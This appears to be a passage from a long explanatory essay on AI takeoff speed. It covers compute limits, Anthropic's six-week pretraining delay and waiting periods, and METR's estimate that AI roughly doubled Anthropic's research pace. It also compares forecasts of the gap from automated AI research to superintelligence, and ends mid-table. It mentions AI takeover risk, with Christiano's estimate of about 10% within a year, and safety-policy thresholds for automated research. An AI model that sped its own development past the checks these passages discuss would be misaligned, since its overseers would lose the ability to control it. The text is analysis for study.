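Physics allows far more computing than companies can now buy. The physicist Rolf Landauer calculated in 1961 that there is a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each calculation. If a calculation has to erase a few hundred bits, chips could in principle become about a million times as efficient, though today's kind of transistor would stop improving much earlier. Energy use has even more room to grow, because the Earth receives about 170 million times as much power from the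 Sun as a gigawatt data centre uses.

Together these two factors allow about a 10¹⁴-fold increase. Fivefold annual growth would use that up in 20 years, and 1.49-fold annual growth would take about 80. Engineers might get past Landauer's minimum with computers that avoid erasing information, or build data centres in space, but a few more powers of ten would add only a few years at the faster rate.

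Ordinary limits would apply much earlier. If data centres use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030 and their use keeps doubling every five years, by about 2055 they would need as much electricity as the whole world uses in 2030. Growth at the current rate therefore cannot continue for several more decades, though physics gives no reason to expect AI to stop short of superintelligence.

### Deliberate delay

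Companies and governments can also slow AI on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

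The delay may have very little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the delay and found that it postpones them by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The number is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the run can use whatever the researchers learn before it starts.

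In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. In the AI Futures Project's model, such waits matter more than the delayed run if companies apply them to every improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The time between the two would therefore grow by one and a half to three months.

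Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to one AI model after another, but it stays short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

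The waiting period lengthens the time between generations. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor, which isn't quite right because a control rod instead reduces how many neutrons each neutron leads to. The waiting period is the kind of fixed feedback delay that Li and colleagues studied, so it could stop the curve of AI progress from becoming vertical and still leave it extremely steep.

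A delay of years would take much more than this. Amodei thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, since America's lead is too short for it to slow down alone for long. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed measures to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments agreed to those measures but companies kept buying chips, progress could be unusually fast once the restrictions ended, because researchers could use computing power that had gone unused for years.

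## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

If spending and the supply of chips grow more slowly after 2030, AI can keep improving at its present speed only if researchers get more out of each dollar and chip. AI could help by doing part of the research. The best evidence that it already does comes from Anthropic, where progress seems to have roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That could be the start of a feedback loop or a one-time gain from better tools.

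### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the work.

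In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR called it highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

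| Estimate | Pace multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3–3 |
| Index scores, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 |
| The same scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | | 1.1–2.9 |
| Index scores, models from all developers | 1.4 | |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

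The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its rate didn't otherwise change. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. Including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

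Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. METR said much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

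There were smaller problems too. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and one of the evaluators had received a job offer from the company, which they turned down.

Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In August the company had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

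Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, though the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

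### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw "signs of life". Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from people working with AI.

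The 80% figure is the weakest of METR's main numbers because METR doesn't show the reasons for it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it should be below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but Anthropic also uses computing power to test ideas. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a good reason to give them more chips.

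Tadepalli borrows a model from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers three times as productive, and Anthropic triples their computing to match. Progress becomes three times as fast, because the exponents on researcher productivity (0.55) and computing (0.45) add up to 1. Measured in doublings, AI accounts for 55% of that gain and the extra chips account for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions gives about 44% to AI and 36% to chips.

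The result depends on chips being fairly easy to get. If each extra chip cost Anthropic much more than the last, it would have bought fewer, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. Tadepalli calculates that the cost of adding computing power would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the total doubled for that share to return to 80%.

An account of the past year could fairly credit AI with the gains from both faster researchers and extra chips, since the chips were worth buying only because AI had made researchers faster. But forecasts for the next five years should separate the two, because a feedback loop that requires more chips each time AI improves will slow down when growth in the chip supply does.

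Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, started from the same doubling and worked out how much AI must be helping each researcher:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more training compute. If only the algorithms sped up, they had to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because of the uncertainty.
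2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the computing for experiments grew no faster than before, labour had to become more productive by the square of that amount, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that by now the gain is about tenfold.

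Informal estimates from Anthropic's staff are around 12-fold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But her second step leaves out the extra chips that Tadepalli thinks the company provided. If computing for experiments grew in proportion to researchers' productivity, no squaring is needed, and a gain of two to three times would have been enough at the start. Outsiders would need to know how much computing Anthropic's researchers had in 2025 and 2026 to tell which estimate is more accurate.

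### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

METR has criticised Anthropic for relying on its employees' opinions. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

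The lowest answer staff could choose was a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that this could mean anything from 0% to just under 50%. Five of the 16 participants first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR thought Anthropic might have nudged staff towards reassuring answers, because it questioned only people who had given worrying ones and told everyone that the survey was meant to help rule the capability in or out.

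When METR published the review in May, it said it nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests and months of public use supported that conclusion. It also objected that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because progress could still become much faster if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research. The November assessment described a milder case, with a large speed-up and people still in charge.

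Employees can also overestimate how much AI helps. In a METR study in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, though METR believes that AI had begun to speed programmers up by early 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

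In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considers what a fourfold gain would literally mean. Anthropic would have to value keeping its AI as much as having employees who, without AI, did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. Cotra's tenfold estimate uses the same demanding standard.

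An experiment can avoid these problems by timing the work instead of asking about it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same program for training a model. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

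This was a small pilot with a single task, where success is easy to measure with a stopwatch. But it suggests that AI's help was still growing quickly during 2026, which a feedback loop requires.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's best-known public measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI model and finds the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. Task length is the time a person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may itself work for more or less than two hours.

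When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but had only six data points. A later version with more models supported the faster trend. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, so horizons were growing roughly tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Other estimates for recent years are slightly longer, at around four months.

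The task lengths that Understanding AI lists show the change:

| Model | Released | Length of task (human time) | Average doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The last column does not prove that doublings keep getting shorter, because each figure depends on two uncertain measurements, and the uncertainty has grown as models have approached the limits of the test. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than any single estimate. Whether a model is above the trend also depends on the required success rate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50%, but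 on it or slightly below at 80%.

The same article estimated a horizon of about 40 hours for the next model, Claude Mythos, but the longest task in the test took people 30 hours. METR therefore needed harder tasks just when people most wanted to know whether progress was accelerating.

METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

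That result matters for the feedback loop because designing a good test is part of AI research. Even if a company's AI can write and run any experiment, someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared the record of AI progress with eight possible curves, including a straight line, a line with one bend, an exponential and a hyperbola. A flexible curve can fit past data well just because it is flexible, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of the record and checked how well it predicted the next six months. It then added another data point and repeated the test.

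Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it used: its own index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and a combined score for mathematics. Across those three, the best overall fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier kinds of model. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts at each and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their training on such conditions, which may be why progress there didn't speed up. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

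Two straight lines are poor evidence for a feedback loop, because if better AI were making the next improvement come sooner, the line for reasoning models should bend upward. The timing doesn't fit a loop either, because progress sped up in 2024, and the best model at the end of that year had a time horizon of 40 minutes, so AI can't have been doing much of the research. People invented a better way to train models, companies put a lot of computing into it, and progress moved to a steeper line.

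Epoch AI couldn't rule out a curve that keeps bending, because several such curves predicted individual measures about as well. Its data also end before most of the year that METR studied. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so it already includes the arrival of reasoning models. Reasoning models therefore can't easily explain all of a further doubling at Anthropic. They might explain some of it, because the comparison period averages the slow months before they arrived with the faster months after, which makes the following year look more exceptional than it was.

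### Discoveries and everyday work

Developers can train models to do well on benchmarks more easily than they can train them to solve open problems, so counting discoveries is a useful check on whether AI is speeding up research outside the AI companies. Researchers could count proofs, faster algorithms or newly found security flaws, though more flaws might turn up simply because more people were looking.

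A single famous result, such as an AI system's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, can't show that discoveries are coming more often. A clear rise in the rate of mathematical discoveries would show that a field of research can speed up before superintelligence exists, but it wouldn't prove that AI is improving itself, since most mathematical problems have little to do with building better AI.

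Skill at famous problems also doesn't guarantee skill at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A high score on the index therefore doesn't prove that a model can do an employee's job. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the same index, so if scores start rising twice as fast, the speed at which AI is becoming useful might have changed by much less or much more.

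### A feedback loop or a one-off gain

A single gain in research productivity doesn't speed up progress for long. For example, assume λ and β both equal 1 in the growth equation for AI research, and research effort grows 2.4-fold a year. If a new tool doubled that effort once and then never improved, algorithms would at first improve twice as fast as before. But researchers would also use up the easier ideas twice as fast, so progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast as before the tool after one year, and about 1.1 times after two.

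To keep the pace doubled, AI's contribution would have to grow 2.4-fold every year, from twofold to almost fivefold after one year and more than elevenfold after two. Other values of λ and β would make the gain fade faster or more slowly. This is a simple version of Cotra's third step, and it implies that the duration of a speed-up is more informative than its size.

Anthropic's faster pace had lasted about a year when METR finished its work, and METR thought AI was responsible for more of the speedup at the end of that period than at the beginning. That is hard to explain with a single improvement in tools. It fits a feedback loop in which each model gave researchers more help than the last in producing a better one. The 1.8-fold difference between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 also fits a feedback loop. But a steady rise in the number of chips per researcher would also fit this evidence, and Anthropic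 hasn't published the figures needed to distinguish between these explanations.

No public evidence shows that the feedback loop can sustain its own acceleration. That would require the pace to keep rising even if staff and chips grew no faster than before, and so far one doubling has been measured, at one company. If the multiplier were still near two at the end of 2027, AI would be helping just enough to offset the growing difficulty of the research. If it had reached four by then without an unusual increase in computing, returns above 1 would be much easier to believe.

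*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic removed the details of that analysis. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

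## How long the gap between the two events would be

The most detailed forecasts put superintelligence roughly one to two years after AI takes over the coding at a leading AI company. By the time of that takeover, AI research would be moving several times faster than it could with people alone. If that speedup counts as the Singularity, the gap would be roughly one to two years. With a stricter threshold, the gap would be shorter, or superintelligence would come first. The forecasters are very unsure, and their ranges run from a few months to many decades.

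### How the threshold changes the gap

Suppose that the pace multiplier starts at 1 and doubles every six months, and that superintelligence is ten years of progress away at the old pace. After *t* months the multiplier is 2^(*t*/6). The progress made so far, measured in months at the old pace, is

$$\int_0^t 2^{s/6}\,ds = \frac{6}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t/6}-1\right)$$

This reaches 120 months when *t* is about 23, so ten years of progress fit into less than two years. The multiplier passes 2 after six months, 10 after about 20 months and 100 after about 40. The table gives the gap in months for these thresholds and for superintelligence at other distances.

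| Distance to superintelligence at the old pace | Superintelligence arrives after | Gap if the Singularity starts at 2× | Gap at 10× | Gap at 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14 months | 8 | −6 | −26 |
| 10 years | 23 months | 17 | 3 | −16.5 |
| 30 years | 32 months | 26 | 13 | −7 |
| 100 years | 43 months | 37 | 23 | 3 |

Two people could agree on the date of every event in the ten-year row and still disagree about whether rapid progress or superintelligence came first. Increasing the distance to superintelligence from ten years of progress to 100 delays it by only 19 months, because progress is so fast by then.

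The gap also depends on how fast the multiplier grows. If it doubled every year instead of every six months, superintelligence in the ten-year case would arrive after 36 months, which is four months before progress became ten times as fast rather than three months after.

The multiplier in this example applies to AI research. If the Singularity requires other technology to speed up too, it starts later and every gap in the table shrinks or becomes more negative.

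### Forecasts since 1993

Few forecasters have said outright how long the gap would be, but most have said enough for readers to work it out. Bostrom (2009) came close to stating it in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book. He thought progress from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be much quicker than progress to human-level AI, and described one scenario in which it takes weeks or hours.

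The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario in which a fictional company's AI takes over AI research. Several of its authors work at the AI Futures Project, which has since revised its forecasts repeatedly.

| Forecast | What starts the Singularity | Gap to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman minds, arriving between 2005 and 2030 | Zero, or minus a few days or months |
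| Yudkowsky, 1998 | The first enhanced mind, or the first self-improving program | A generation, or less than a second |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Mature nanotechnology, on a low threshold | A few years, or negative if superintelligence comes first |
| More, 1998 | Nothing, since progress never becomes vertical | Undefined |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Machine intelligence far beyond all human brains, in 2045 | Probably negative, by up to 16 years |
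| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI software improving five times as fast as people alone could improve it | 9 months in the scenario |
| AI Futures Project, February 2026 | AI taking over all coding at an AI company | About 1 or 2 years, depending on the author |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI taking over all AI research, probably in 2027 | Often less than a year, to AI that matches the top experts |

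The recent forecasts mostly have positive gaps, but their authors date fast progress from a speed-up in AI research alone.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which people define in many ways, and forecasts these milestones instead:

- Automated coder: an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
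- Superhuman AI researcher: an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence: an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the typical professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

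Only the last of these clearly meets Bostrom's definition. A top-expert-dominating AI might be no better than the best person in each field, though no single person is the best in every field.

*AI 2027* used a stronger version of the automated coder, which it called a "superhuman coder." With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it had researchers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer.

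### How *AI 2027* arrived at nine months

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explained the calculation behind the scenario. They assumed that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training runs get no larger afterwards. They guessed how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, and how much faster AI would make the work. They then ran simulations in which the speed-up grew as AI progressed.

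For example, they guessed that people would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human researcher. At 25 times the human pace, that work would take about nine months, and at 250 times, less than one month. If the pace rises from 25 to 250 times by a constant percentage for each equal portion of the work, the step takes about three and a half months.

| Milestone | Pace multiplier for AI software | Median date | Months before superintelligence (median dates) | Months before superintelligence (scenario) |
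|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | March 2027 | 13 | 9 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | July 2027 | 9 | 4 |
| Vastly superhuman AI researcher | 250 | November 2027 | 5 | 1 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | April 2028 | 0 | 0 |

The multiplier in the first row is only 5, even though the AI speeds up coding about a hundredfold, because a coder does little to shorten experiments or choose what to try next.

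The forecasters were very uncertain about these medians. Their 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100, so the gap after the superhuman coder could be anything from three months to more than 70 years. The last step was the most uncertain. They thought people might need 95 years for it, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. At 2,000 times the human pace, a million years of work would take five centuries. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

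### Research taste

In December 2025, the Project replaced this calculation with a simulation, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the simulation, AI takes over coding, then decides what to research, and then improves itself without people. The simulation also accounts for growth in computing power, which the *AI 2027* calculation left out.

The length of the gap depends heavily on research taste, meaning skill at choosing a research direction, picking experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the coding, more coding help adds little, because the company has a limited number of chips for experiments. Better taste still helps, because researchers learn more from each experiment. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last.

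Under Lifland's median assumptions, taste alone isn't enough to make the doublings get faster, and each takes 20% longer than the one before. They do get faster in 38% of the simulations. Whether they get faster is close to the question of whether returns to research are above 1, and is similarly uncertain. In either case, extra chips and better coding shorten the gap somewhat.

The simulation gave a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance in less than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the simulation doesn't include AI that designs chips, builds hardware or automates the rest of the economy. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) gives Lifland's median for this interval as about two years and Kokotajlo's as about one.

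In August the Project began to simulate the training of each new model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that this made the fastest outcomes less likely. According to the same update, Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations, because he thought real research might contain delays that an idealised model misses. In many simulations he capped the interval at two, five or ten years, because AI would probably speed up chip production if the wait became long.

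### The revision of 10 November 2026

The Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier five days after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. They must think the superhuman researcher would often lead to AI that matches the top experts within the same year, because the two forecasts are so close together.

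Lifland and colleagues used METR's guess that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration to calculate that AI alone had sped up progress about 1.7-fold. In August, they had thought so large a speed-up by November very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, gave it less than a 4% chance. In *AI 2027*, AI provided the same speed-up five months later.

They then estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

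| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

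The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use information from one company. If AI's share of the acceleration were closer to Tadepalli's 44%, the factor would be about 1.4 instead of 1.7, and the case for 2027 would be weaker.

The last row relies on the few simulations that matched the speed-up, which were the ones with the most aggressive assumptions. The Project's model had failed to predict that speed-up, and if it failed for some reason other than overly cautious assumptions, the aggressive ones may be wrong too. The date also moves later when the Project requires the simulations to match its estimate for May 2026, a speed-up of 1.2. The Project offers several explanations for the model's failure but calls the analysis highly preliminary.

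### Christiano's economic test

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, proposed using economic growth to discuss the speed of change without defining intelligence. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he asked whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He expected that it would. People call this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with the alternative, since an economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, roughly six times as fast as today's.

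The answer depends on how quickly growth speeds up. If the growth rate rises exponentially, a four-year doubling of output comes first whenever the growth rate takes more than about 13 months to double. This is true whatever growth rate the economy starts from.

In a slow takeoff, the economy would double over a four-year period before it doubled in a single year, so people would see at least four years of extraordinary growth first. If the Singularity begins with the four-year doubling, and only a superintelligence could cause the one-year doubling, then superintelligence would probably arrive after the Singularity began, and could arrive years after. But a superintelligence could also appear while output was still growing at its ordinary rate, so doubling times alone can't establish when superintelligence arrives.

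Christiano now takes that last possibility seriously. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same period closer to 10% than 1%. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. His reason, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that automating AI development could rapidly increase both the quality and the quantity of the labour that goes into it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thinks AI companies should stop work on better algorithms "right now".

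If superintelligence arrived in 2027, it would come before any four-year doubling of world output, so the gap measured by output would be negative. The takeoff could still be slow in Christiano's sense if output later doubled over four years before doubling in one. His old argument and his new forecast are therefore compatible, although the new forecast leaves people much less time to see superintelligence coming.

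### Surveys and panels

Surveys of AI researchers have given much later dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether respondents estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability, which suggests many had no settled view.

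In an earlier survey that AI Impacts ran in 2022, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of human-level AI. The median chance of a dramatic increase in the rate of technological progress, such as a tenfold one, over the same period was 80%. Researchers were therefore more confident of something like a Singularity than of something like superintelligence. Their answers don't show which event would come first, but they fit a gap of many years more easily than the Project's forecasts do.

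The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed it would happen this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's work at Anthropic.

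A late date for human-level AI doesn't imply a long gap after it. Kokotajlo suspects that a later date would mean a shorter gap, because companies would have built up enormous amounts of computing power by the time they found the right methods. In the Project's simulations, a later date tends to come with a longer gap, because assumptions that make AI research speed up early also make it speed up later. Someone could therefore accept the panel's date of 2050 and expect a gap of either weeks or decades.

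### Definitions, returns and distrust of models

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Mowshowitz counts an AI that can fully automate AI research as a form of superintelligence, whereas the Project expects several harder steps between the two. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, shows how much the definitions matter. He estimates the time from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work, which he gives an even chance of arriving by 2034, to each of two later events.

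| Event after AI that can do 90% of knowledge work | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI that could produce a century of technology in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander uses "Bostromian superintelligence" to mean AI that could make a century of technological progress in a year, though Bostrom's definition doesn't mention technology. That pace is a multiplier of 100. If the threshold for the Singularity is also 100, such an AI would start it almost by definition once people gave it laboratories and factories, and the gap would be zero or slightly negative. In the future Alexander considers most likely, AI can do most knowledge work in 2031, Bostromian superintelligence follows in the late 2030s, and economic output rises sharply at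 about the same time or shortly after.

Alexander also expects AI to spread through the economy slowly. His median estimate is that it will take ten years to go from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work to AI that actually does half of it, but he allows only four years for AI to surpass the top geniuses. Superhuman AI may therefore arrive before ordinary workplaces change.

People who agree on definitions still disagree about returns to research. Alexander prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's partly because he can't fully follow the argument that a shortage of chips won't slow algorithmic progress. He also gives a reason for a long gap that most models leave out, which is that many people usually have to use and tinker with one generation of technology before anyone has the idea for the next. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no intelligence could produce a century's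 worth of technological progress in a year. Alexander doesn't find this conclusive, since people in 2025 made more progress in a year than people around 4000 BC made in a century.

In Tom Davidson's older model for Open Philanthropy, the length of the gap depends strongly on the inputs to research. Davidson guessed that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (chips and better algorithms together) as training AI to do 20% of them. His median estimate for crossing that range was only three years, because investment and automation increased while algorithms improved. If the inputs stopped growing, the same 10,000-fold increase would take much longer.

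Distrust of models accounts for much of the rest. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the Project's original model because changing only its assumption about whether longer tasks get easier or harder to master could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The Project partly accepted this criticism, and in August it gave most weight instead to estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. METR doesn't estimate the gap itself because its model stops before superintelligence.

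Distrust of a model can shorten a forecast as well as lengthen it. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. But he shortened the interval after the automated coder, because he thought the factors the model omitted from that period mostly made its forecast too slow.

In late November 2026, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, whose estimates of returns in computer chess were below 1. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so the two disagree far more about median dates than about whether the next two years are dangerous.

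### How earlier forecasts fared

No forecast of the gap has been properly tested, because neither event has happened. The best available check is the same forecasters' dates for earlier milestones, which have changed a lot. The table shows median forecasts for the automated coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
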